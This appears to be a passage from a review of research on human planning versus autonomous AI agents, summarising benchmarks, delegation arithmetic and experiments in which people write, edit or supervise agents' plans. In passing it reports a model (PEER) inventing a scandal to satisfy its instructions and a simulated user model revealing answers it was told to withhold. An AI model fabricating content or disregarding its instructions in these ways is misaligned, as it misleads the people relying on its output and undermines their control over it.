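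METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas requests at work often depend on information the agent has not been given. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for tasks its own researchers delegate to agents. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers also changed what they delegated, so better choices of task may account for part of the rise.

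Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

Some published success rates include runs in which people intervened. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in OpenAI's January to July figures required at least one intervention.

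Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam calculates that, for tasks agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal, Naam estimates the task length for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

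The comparison shows that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to what someone can safely leave to an agent, but the agents' ability may not explain the whole gap. If more than a fifth of a company's requests are impossible or too vague to carry out, no agent can complete 80 per cent of them, however short the tasks are. Still, people do make vague requests, and an agent working alone has to cope with them.

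Other tests also show weaknesses in open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Designing a test largely means deciding what is worth doing, and no program can check that decision. On this evidence, autonomous planning is weakest where the agent has to choose its own aims.

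### What people gain and lose by leaving the agent alone

The most obvious gain is time. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, in an experiment with 24 developers. In Ask mode, Copilot answers questions and the developer changes the code, while in Agent mode Copilot makes the changes itself. The tasks were typical of those developers face when they join a project and work with its existing code. Agent mode cut the average completion time by 61.7 per cent. It also lowered workload by 57.4 per cent on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about factors such as mental demand and effort.

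The code was not significantly more correct. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the two modes produce equally good code.

Autonomy also lets one person run several jobs at once. In October 2026, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. More than two thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time. Nobody can discuss every step with four agents, and the agents would be much slower if they had to wait for answers.

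Whether delegation saves a person time depends on how often it works and how long it takes to check. Suppose that someone needs h hours to do a task by hand and c hours to describe it to an agent and check the result. The agent succeeds with probability s, and after a failure the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time is c + (1 − s)h, which is less than h whenever

c < s × h

At OpenAI's March success rate of 23 per cent, giving an agent a three-hour task saves time on average if describing the task and checking the result take less than about 41 minutes. At the October rate of 46 per cent, the limit is about 83 minutes. An agent can therefore be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. This calculation assumes that the person recognises every failure, and it leaves out the price of computing. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of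 agent work a day.

Some failures are hard to recognise, especially when the agent has misread the request. In the lighthouse example, a person taking turns with the agent could object on seeing a first paragraph about architecture instead of shipwrecks. If the agent works alone, the person finds out only when the entry is finished, by which time every later choice may rest on the same misunderstanding. Ordinary errors can spread in the same way. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

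People may also understand the result less well. In their experiment, Appelt and Glauben found that developers using Agent mode went from actively collaborating to passively supervising, and they fear this could lead to over-reliance and a loss of skill. This concern is especially relevant to the experiment's tasks because a developer who joins a project has to learn its code as well as change it. Someone who finishes in 23 minutes instead of an hour has had less time to learn, and may find the agent's next change harder to check.

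## When does a plan from a person help the model?

A person's plan is most useful when it contains something the model needs and can't easily find out. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell a coding agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who notices when the script mishandles an unusual month-end case. The agent might never find those rules in the files. The accountant can also use the plan to explain what the script is for and what would count as finished.

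A plan can also do harm. The model may act on a false premise in the plan, as PEER did when it invented a scandal to satisfy its instructions. Someone who plans before seeing the website or the data may ask for a step that is impossible or pointless, and a more detailed plan is likely to contain more such steps. Detail can also make a capable model use a worse method than it would have chosen itself.

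### Human subgoals on 104 live web tasks

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) measured how well a web agent performs when given a good plan. They used 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had marked the points that a successful attempt at each task must pass through. GPT-5 nano turned these points into short plans, and the researchers corrected the wording by hand, so the content of the plans came from people even though the model wrote much of the phrasing.

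The models planned the same tasks in ordinary language and in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that lists the conditions that must hold before each action and the effects that hold after it. One task was to find the current deals at Great Escape, an amusement park on the Six Flags website. The human plan has two steps, which are to go to the park's page and then to its ticket store. GPT-5 nano's plan in ordinary language has five, including a final report on the terms of each offer and what to do if the site has no section for deals.

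| GPT-5 nano's plans compared with the human plans | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of subgoals (human plans: 3.0) | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Human steps that match one model step | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps that the model split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps that the model covered only in part | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing from the model's plan | 4.2% | 2.2% |
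| Model steps that match no human step | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Average number of actions in execution (human plans: 7.1) | 11.9 | 8.9 |

The model rarely left anything out. Its plans were longer than the human plans because it divided steps and added new ones, which was partly a sensible response to knowing less. It planned from the homepage and had to allow for several places where the deals might be. The experts' marks referred to actual pages, so the human plan already contained the location.

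Aghzal and colleagues then kept the human plans fixed and tested how well models carried them out. GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in 38.5 per cent of the plans and succeeded at 36.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 nano did worse with its own plans in ordinary language than with the human plans, but only slightly worse with its own plans in PDDL, a stricter format. Planning in PDDL therefore gave it most of the benefit of a human plan.

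A small calculation shows why better planning could not have helped much more. Suppose that a plan is right with probability q, that the agent carries out a right plan with probability e, and that a wrong plan always fails. Then

P(success) = q × e

If all the human plans were right (q = 1), the agent carried out a right plan 36.4 per cent of the time (e = 0.364). At that rate, a planner that is right 80 per cent of the time would give a success rate of about 29 per cent. Perfecting the planner would add only seven points, while doubling the reliability of execution would add 29 points with the same planner. Many of the execution errors were basic. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that did not exist. In the Six Flags task, the agent repeatedly opened a menu and failed to select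 the park.

Planning and execution are less separate than this formula assumes, because a new plan can sometimes get around an obstacle. Success rose substantially when Aghzal and colleagues let the agent write a second plan after a failure. Yet the new plans resembled the human ones less. In ordinary language, the share of model steps that matched a human step fell from 70.6 to 65.0 per cent. How closely a plan resembles an expert's is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work. Its apparent quality is also a poor guide, since its correlation with success was at most 0.18 in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026).

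The three models were small and cheap, so their success rates are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do. GPT-5 nano also judged every result, and the researchers agreed with its final verdict in 43 of the 50 cases they checked. That error rate makes the gap between GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku uncertain, but correcting the errors probably wouldn't raise a success rate of 36 per cent to a high one.

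### What people contribute to coding sessions

Anthropic studied people directing stronger agents in their own work, using about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included which approach to take and what would count as done, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. By this count, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, as mentioned earlier.

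The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

| Measure | Novices | More expert users |
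|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed without any code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Verified success means the model rated the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. Profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

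These are correlations, although Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users in the same broad group of occupations. Experts may still choose more suitable tasks or have better-organised projects. They also keep steering the model after the first prompt, as the results for troubled sessions suggest, so their initial plans can't account for all of their better results.

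The measures of expertise and success also overlap. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests count as evidence of success, so such a user could score higher on both measures without getting better code. The gap between novices and others remains when the measure is partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. But the same model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert because the session went well.

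Experts get 12 actions per prompt and novices get 5, a factor of 2.4. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model, each step up the expertise scale went with 9 per cent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that makes about 41 per cent more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41). Much of the raw difference therefore comes from what experts work on and when, rather than from how they direct the agent.

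Both studies are consistent with the idea that a human plan helps more when its author knows more about the task. The web experts knew where to find the right pages, and the more successful Claude Code users knew their subject. But even with an expert's plan, the web agents still failed at nearly two thirds of the tasks or more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar limit with the files that developers write to explain a project's conventions and workflow to coding agents. In 288 runs, the files made no detectable difference to whether the code was correct, though the experiment could have missed effects of up to 10 points for Claude and 15 for OpenAI's Codex. The agents failed because they could not write the necessary code, and knowing more about the project did not help.

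### When a sound procedure gets in the way

Some plans are sensible in general but unsuitable for a particular model. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix real software faults under eight plan settings. The standard plan follows programmers' usual practice: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and check the result. All four models fixed fewer faults without it. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which tended to follow much the same steps without being told to.

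Leaving one step out of the plan could do more harm than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted the final check, because it relied on that check to find and correct its bad repairs. It still tended to check when it had no plan, so perhaps the incomplete plan led it to treat checking as unnecessary. The results for DeepSeek-R1 exaggerate the pattern, because the altered plans led it to write hundreds of malformed commands, which ended many runs early.

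Even the complete plan caused some failures. Writing a test that reproduces a fault is difficult, and models sometimes wrote a wrong one and then kept revising their repairs in failed attempts to pass it. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the fault. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to begin by running the project's existing tests, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer faults, probably because the long output distracted it from the fault. A human programmer can ignore most of that output, so a step that is easy for a person may seriously hinder a model.

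Too much detail causes similar problems. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", which are folders of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. A skill is a kind of reusable plan. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length ones 21.5, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7.

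On 13 of the tasks, the skills lowered the pass rate. Some prescribed a needlessly complicated method, some replaced a better method the agent would have used by default, and some directed the agent to a tool it could not debug. Li and colleagues attribute all these failures to skills that described a single correct procedure but gave no guidance on when to use something simpler.

The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what a skill would add to an arbitrary task, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Some of the gain may come from the scripts rather than the instructions. The differences between fields are more informative than the average. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research, where models already know more of the usual procedures.

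### Do stronger models still benefit?

The human contribution would matter less if models could write equally good procedures themselves. Li and colleagues tested this with three agents, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered their pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. Some self-written skills were wrong but written with confidence. Others failed because, for example, the agent never found the skill or spent too much effort writing it.

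Models can also make a good human procedure worse by rewriting it. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), six models rewrote skills written by experts without learning whether the changes had helped. The first rewrite lowered the average pass rate on the SkillsBench tasks by 7.1 points, and thirty rounds lowered it by 14.6 points.

In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that model-written procedures often did better than handcrafted ones on 382 workplace tasks. The researchers put each procedure directly into the prompt, so the models didn't have to find it. They had also adapted the handcrafted procedures from public sources, which may have contained little that the models didn't already know. Whether a person wrote the procedure may therefore matter less than whether its author knew something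 the model didn't.

An experiment from November 2026 isolates this effect, although models wrote all the plans. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents data from machines such as bearings, batteries and engines. Each agent had two hours to write a program that would diagnose faults or predict wear in equipment it had never seen. When an agent finished, a separate session of GPT-6 Astra described the agent's method in a plan of up to about 500 words, without code. A second agent then built a new program from the plan.

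Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. They also had each model write plans from the task description and file layout, without seeing any of the data. The score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that the new program removes.

| Source of the plan | Luna executes | Astra executes |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, after working with the data | 36.8 | 44.2 (its own run, no written plan) |
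| Luna, after working with the data | 31.0 (its own run, no written plan) | 31.5 |
| Astra, without seeing the data | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna, without seeing the data | 26.0 | 28.0 |

With Luna's plans, Astra's performance fell almost to Luna's level. In 16 of 44 comparisons, its program made exactly the same predictions as Luna's, even though Astra wrote its code from scratch. When both models planned before seeing the data, Astra's plans were only about 1.5 points better. Most of Astra's advantage came from what it learned by trying things on the data. The experts' plans for the web tasks benefited similarly, because they drew on knowledge of the actual pages.

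In the lower half of the table, Astra lost 14.7 points when it followed a plan it had written before looking at the data. A person who directs a strong agent with a plan based only on a general idea of the task may cause a similar loss. The agents in this experiment were told to depart from the plan only where it conflicted with the task. Plans that Astra wrote without seeing the data made little difference when Luna could treat them as advice.

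Plans also didn't help a model that struggled to carry them out. Qwen3.6, which is small enough to run on a single workstation, delivered a working program in 57 per cent of its runs without a plan, but in only 32 per cent with Astra's plans, which were often elaborate. With Luna's simpler plans, the rate fell only slightly, to 53 per cent.

The same expert knowledge can affect strong models very differently. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an expert's code for five simulated robot tasks and let them improve their programs over two rounds of feedback. The human-written programs succeeded 82 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 reached 81 per cent at one of its settings, but GPT-6 Astra reached only 48. At Opus 5's highest reasoning setting, 24 per cent of its first program was new code,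 and its success rate rose from 45 to 74 per cent. For Astra and three other models, only 4 to 7 per cent of the code was new, and they gained at most 7 points.

The researchers conclude that expert skills limit weaker models but give stronger ones something to build on. "Weaker" must mean weaker at this kind of work, since Astra was the best agent in the machine-data experiment. Human methods also weren't always the best available. On a cable-routing task, the human program succeeded 47 per cent of the time, while every model finished with a success rate between 72 and 83 per cent.

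A person may also want an agent to follow a plan for reasons other than a higher success rate. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents AI-written plans that differed in which of two useful records to read first. In customer-service tasks, switching the plan caused a change of 82 to 100 percentage points in how often the agent began with a given record. Compared with having no plan, the success rate changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 points, which could be due to chance. A small effect on success is unsurprising because the agent could read the records in either order and the plans gave it no new knowledge. But the results show that a plan can give a person a great deal of control over an agent without making the agent more successful.

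Nearly all of these experiments set the goal in advance, so a plan could help only with reaching it. The agent also learns the goal itself from the accountant's plan. A better model may work out more of the method from the files and data, but it can't find the accountant's purpose there unless someone has written it down.

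## What happens when people edit the model's plan before it runs?

In co-planning, an agent drafts a plan and a person edits it before any code runs. An accountant, for example, can add a missing reconciliation rule to a plan the agent drafted from the files, without having to write the whole plan. This seems to combine the knowledge of both with a few minutes of reading, though experiments only partly support it. People who can edit a plan in detail tend to feel more in control of the result. In the largest experiment, however, their edits fixed some faulty plans but introduced errors into some correct ones, and average accuracy did not reliably improve.

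### From a draft to an accepted plan

*Magentic-UI* describes an agent from Microsoft Research that can browse the web, write and run code, and handle files. When a user types a request, the lead component, called the Orchestrator, asks a question if the request is unclear. It then drafts a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out, such as the web browser or the code writer. The user can add, delete or rewrite steps on the screen, describe a change in a message, or ask for a new draft. The Orchestrator updates the plan after each round of changes, and execution begins only when the user accepts the plan.

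Suppose a user asks for a charger for a Microsoft Surface laptop, and the draft plan begins with a search on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's website sells the official charger, they can redirect the agent just by changing the shop's name in the plan. The request was clear, so the Orchestrator would have had no reason to ask which shop to use.

The developers wrote plans as plain lists because many users would have struggled to read computer programs, even though programs can express more complicated procedures. On three of the four benchmarks, the median plan had two steps. A user can check a plan that short in seconds, but it leaves most decisions to execution, where the user can't review them in advance. If the Orchestrator judges during the work that the accepted plan no longer fits, it drafts a new one for the user to approve.

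### What a helper adds to Magentic-UI

The developers first tested the agent alone, running on OpenAI's o4-mini. It completed 82.2 per cent of the tasks in WebVoyager, which uses 15 live websites, and 45.5 per cent in WebGames, a set of interactive puzzles on which people score 95.7 per cent. It answered 27.6 per cent of the questions in AssistantBench, which require long web searches. On GAIA, whose questions may need web research, calculation and attached files, it scored 42.5 per cent, against 92 per cent for people.

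To measure how much a user's help would add, they ran the agent on 162 GAIA questions with a second language model playing the user. The agent now used GPT-4o, a weaker model. The simulated user commented on the draft plan, helped when the agent asked, and supplied an answer if the agent finished without one. Alone, the agent answered 30.3 per cent of the questions correctly. With o4-mini as the user, it answered 42.6 per cent correctly. When the user was GPT-4o with access to notes that included a human-written solution plan, the agent answered 51.9 per cent correctly.

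Better plans may have produced little of this gain. The notes often contained the correct answer, and the simulated user sometimes revealed it despite instructions not to. In the runs with the notes, the simulated user supplied the final answer to 18 per cent of the questions, which would account for most of the 21.6-point gain if all those answers were right. The developers regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human help because a real person can step in at any time, but a real person rarely starts a task with a worked solution.

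They also watched 12 people use the agent for an hour each. The participants ran three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Seven edited plans mainly to add their own preferences. One found editing a draft easier than writing a plan from scratch, but five found the drafts wordy or felt that single steps combined too many things. Three were disappointed because the agent did not take up their changes. Another admitted to being lenient with the plans because they were new to the agent and unsure what it could do.

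### Six everyday tasks, with and without editing

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) divided 248 people into four groups of 60 to 64. One group edited the plan before execution, one supervised the execution, one did both and one did neither. This 2×2 design can show the effect of each kind of involvement and whether the two work better together.

All participants had the same six tasks and started from the same draft plans, three faulty and three correct. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo and worked in a simulation, so no real money changed hands. Editors could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Supervisors saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, comment on it or replace it. The table shows the share of runs that ended with the correct result.

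| Task | Draft plan | Neither | Supervision only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Puts both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Has no step to find the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Has an unnecessary last step | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Weekday alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
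| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task shows how editing a plan can fix a failing task. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The draft plan put both trades under one main step, which looks sensible, but this agent turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. An editor could fix this by splitting the step in two. A supervisor could correct the action on the screen but could not add another step, so supervision alone never helped. Even among the editors, about nine in ten failed, although a tutorial had explained how steps become actions.

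In the alarm task, by contrast, letting people edit the plan made the results worse. The draft was correct, and the agent nearly always succeeded when people left it alone. When people could edit the plan but not supervise the execution, the success rate fell by 20 percentage points. Supervision recovered some of the loss, perhaps because people could correct an action that their own edit had made wrong.

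He and colleagues used a strict significance threshold, p < 0.0125, because they were testing four hypotheses. By that standard the four averages don't differ significantly, so the 56 per cent for people who did both doesn't prove that full involvement is best. Editing produced a significant gain in the currency task and a significant loss in the alarm task. Supervision significantly improved results in the Japan trip task, where the plan was right but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't meet the user's conditions. This last result excludes plans that editors had made worse.

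Editing also lowered the quality of the plans. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7, a small but significant drop. Quality fell significantly in all three tasks with a correct draft and in the television task, where the draft was faulty. Of the three faulty drafts, people improved only the one for the currency task, from 2.0 to about 2.35.

The types of edits people made may explain some of the damage. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, although only the television plan had a step that needed deleting. Deleting a step also removed everything beneath it. Some participants complained that the plans were far too detailed, and they may have removed details the agent needed, such as a time or an account number.

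The benefit of editing is hard to see even after the researchers left out every plan that editing had made worse. Success then averaged 50 per cent with editing only and 58 per cent with both, compared with 54 per cent for the agent alone. This comparison favours the editors because it excludes only their harmful edits. The main analysis may also favour them slightly, because the researchers had excluded four participants who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

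The researchers fixed the correct answers to all six tasks in advance, and participants weren't planning their own trips or setting their own alarms. The experiment therefore measured whether editing made the agent more accurate, but couldn't measure whether it brought the result closer to what a person wanted. The Magentic-UI users gave the latter as their main reason for changing plans.

### Did editing teach people which plans to trust?

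He and colleagues expected that people who worked on a plan would look at it more critically, as programmers do when they search code for faults. They asked each participant whether carrying out the plan would give a correct result. Trust counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5, the top rating, or distrusted a plan rated lower.

In every group, about half the answers were calibrated. Since half the draft plans were correct, a person who trusted all of them would have done as well. In the group that neither edited nor supervised, people trusted faulty plans almost as often as correct ones, on average 86 per cent of the time against 87 per cent. Editing did not improve calibration on any task, and it significantly worsened it on the alarm task.

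This measure is imperfect, because a plan's rating did not always predict the result. The credit card plan scored only 3, yet the agent succeeded with it 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. A participant who trusted it was often right about the outcome but still counted as badly calibrated. The plan for Japan scored 5 and nearly always led to the wrong itinerary. Trust in the currency plan was clearly misplaced, since it failed whenever people could not edit it, yet 89 per cent of those who neither edited nor supervised trusted it.

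The researchers also asked whether people trusted the execution, and compared the answers with the results. About 65 per cent of answers were calibrated in every group, so supervision made no difference here either. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being plausible, since all were well organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that they mostly left the draft plans alone because the plans looked fine.

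People who edited plans reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. They were also less confident about the plans, but this didn't help them pick out the faulty ones, as their trust was no better calibrated than other participants'.

### Which kinds of edit help?

Better editing tools might reduce the effort and the damage. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays a plan as a diagram. Each box is a subtask for a model that specialises in code, mathematics, web search or common sense, and arrows show which results pass from one box to the next. GPT-4o wrote and revised the plans.

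Thirteen people from an industrial research lab repaired plans for eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. The drafts could contain various errors. For four questions, participants could only change boxes and arrows by hand, or comment on the plan and have the model rewrite all of it. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part, which left the rest untouched, and merge or split boxes by hand or with the model's help.

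| Average result | Basic tools | Basic and advanced tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Completeness of the plan (0–3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (1–7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Edits to the diagram matched the person's intent (1–7) | 6.4 | 6.2 |

The advanced tools made editing feel easier but did not improve the result. With them, 33 of 52 final answers were correct, compared with 37 of 52 with the other tools, a difference too small to show that the advanced tools did harm. Completeness was close to its maximum with both sets of tools, yet roughly a third of the final answers were wrong, so missing steps can explain few of the failures. Most of the errors must have been in the details of the steps or in their execution.

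Seven participants preferred to merge or split boxes with the model's help when changing a plan's structure, and none preferred to do everything by hand. Participants still edited by hand to make small, exact corrections, often after the model had made a larger change. Rewriting the whole plan took the least effort, but one participant compared it to rolling dice and worried that it would ruin parts that already worked.

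Merging and splitting with the model's help was associated with better plans and more correct answers than commenting on a selected part. Participants chose their own tools, so the difference may partly reflect which problems they used each tool for. But selecting a part is hard in itself, because the person must find where the fault begins and ends before describing how to fix it.

The researchers then tested the model's repairs separately. They made 1,150 faulty plans by breaking 200 correct ones in known ways, and gave GPT-4o an instruction describing each repair, so nobody had to find the fault. On the 50 arithmetic problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84 per cent of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5 per cent of the time when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. When the repair required a new step, the figures were 86 and 12.8 per cent.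 The model probably could not tell how the other steps depended on the part it was rewriting when it saw only that part, since letting it see the full plan raised its average to 65.7 per cent.

This test gave little support to participants' fear of whole-plan rewrites. For every type of repair, the rewrites left at least 97 per cent of the other steps unchanged on average. But the instructions named the exact steps to change, and a vaguer comment might well disrupt more of the plan.

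### Detailed outlines and the author's intent

Story writing gives clearer evidence that editing a plan increases control. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' 2019 experiment, participants often added an unusual idea to the storyline, but the system left it out of the story. *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with a more detailed outline and a stronger way of making the system follow it. A large model wrote the story, which was about 3,500 words long, while a much smaller model raised the probability of words that fitted the current outline item.

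One study compared DOC with an earlier system in 20 interactive runs. A person wrote a premise, the system drafted an outline, and the person had up to 15 minutes to edit it. With the earlier system, the person spent all the editing time on a brief outline. DOC expanded the outline twice, breaking each event into smaller ones, and the person had five minutes to edit each level.

| Question to the person who edited the outline | Preferred DOC | Preferred the earlier system |
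|---|---|---|
| Which passage better followed your intent? | 80.0% | 17.3% |
| Which system gave you more control? | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Which was more helpful or intuitive? | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Which would you choose again for quality? | 75.0% | 15.0% |

This shows that people preferred to edit a detailed plan with a system that followed it more closely. It doesn't show that editing is better than leaving the outline alone, because people could edit the outline in both systems. The extra detail and the closer following probably both mattered. In a separate test without human editing, 58.5 per cent of the events at the outline's most detailed level appeared at about the right place in the story, compared with 37.8 per cent when Yang and colleagues switched off the smaller model. Even with it on, a person who spent time on the fine details of a DOC outline could expect to lose many of them. These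 were 2022 models, and a current model would probably follow an outline much better.

A later experiment with researchers also found more control without a measurable gain in usefulness. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, gave 16 researchers a document editor in which an agent running on GPT-4o drafted plans for open questions from their own projects. The researchers could edit the steps, and again after seeing some results. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, added 12 and deleted 4. They found it easier to steer the agent towards something helpful than with an ordinary chat window (median rating 4 out of 5, against 3). Their ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly, with a median of 3.5 for both.

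### Can the editor tell a faulty plan from a good one?

These results may differ because of whether the editor could recognise the plan's faults. An author knows what the story is meant to be about, and someone ordering a pizza knows which toppings they like, so both can notice such mistakes by reading the plan. In the currency task, however, the editor had to know how the software would turn a step into an action. The draft contained everything the user had asked for, so comparing it with the request would not reveal the problem.

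Asking people questions about a plan may help them review it more carefully. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what assumption lay behind a step. A second group had to choose the most important step and predict what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

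Ghosh and colleagues found that asking participants about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful, although these reduced overreliance less. Answering both kinds had no clear advantage. The study showed people the finished draft along with the plan, so it did not test editing before execution, but the result suggests that how well people judge a plan they are editing depends partly on what the software asks them to consider.

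Software could also take over some of the checking. He and colleagues propose displaying the agent's expected action beside each step, which would have shown that the currency plan led to only one trade. He, Kim and colleagues suggest automatic warnings when a step has no connection to the rest, or when its inputs don't match the results it receives. They also saw participants check less carefully as they tired, and accept plausible results they would have examined earlier in the session.

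The sizes of the gains and losses in these experiments are a poor guide to what editing does now, because the models are old. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when He and colleagues published their study in 2025. Even with a top-rated plan, it failed about a third of the time, almost always because it supplied a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. Editing the plan would not have prevented most of those failures. Editing's only significant gain came from correcting a fault that might no longer matter, since a modern agent could carry out two trades under one step.

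Newer models also write fewer faulty plans. He, Kim and colleagues asked three models to plan the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5. An editor working with GPT-5-mini would have had 5 plans to repair and 195 to leave alone. As the drafts improve, an editor who can't tell faulty plans from sound ones is more likely to do harm, unless the agent can work around a bad edit.

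The answers to those 200 questions did not depend on who was asking. Even a capable planner can get a plan wrong when it depends on the user's own wishes. An edit improves the result only if the editor notices an error in the draft and knows how to correct it. The accountant can do both when a reconciliation rule is missing, but may be no better than anyone else at seeing that two currency trades need separate steps.

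## What is gained and lost when people and models take turns during the work?

Someone who edits a plan before execution has to foresee what might go wrong. If they can also step in during the work, they can object when they see a hotel they dislike or a chart that looks wrong. But the agent then has to notice their messages, fit them into what it is already doing and judge when to ask a question, and agents have often done all three badly.

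### Who may start a turn

In PEER's interleaved mode, the person and the model strictly alternated. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) dropped this rule. Its framework gives a person and an agent a shared workspace, such as a travel plan that both can edit. The agent can work on the plan, send a message or wait, and either side can send several messages without waiting for a reply.

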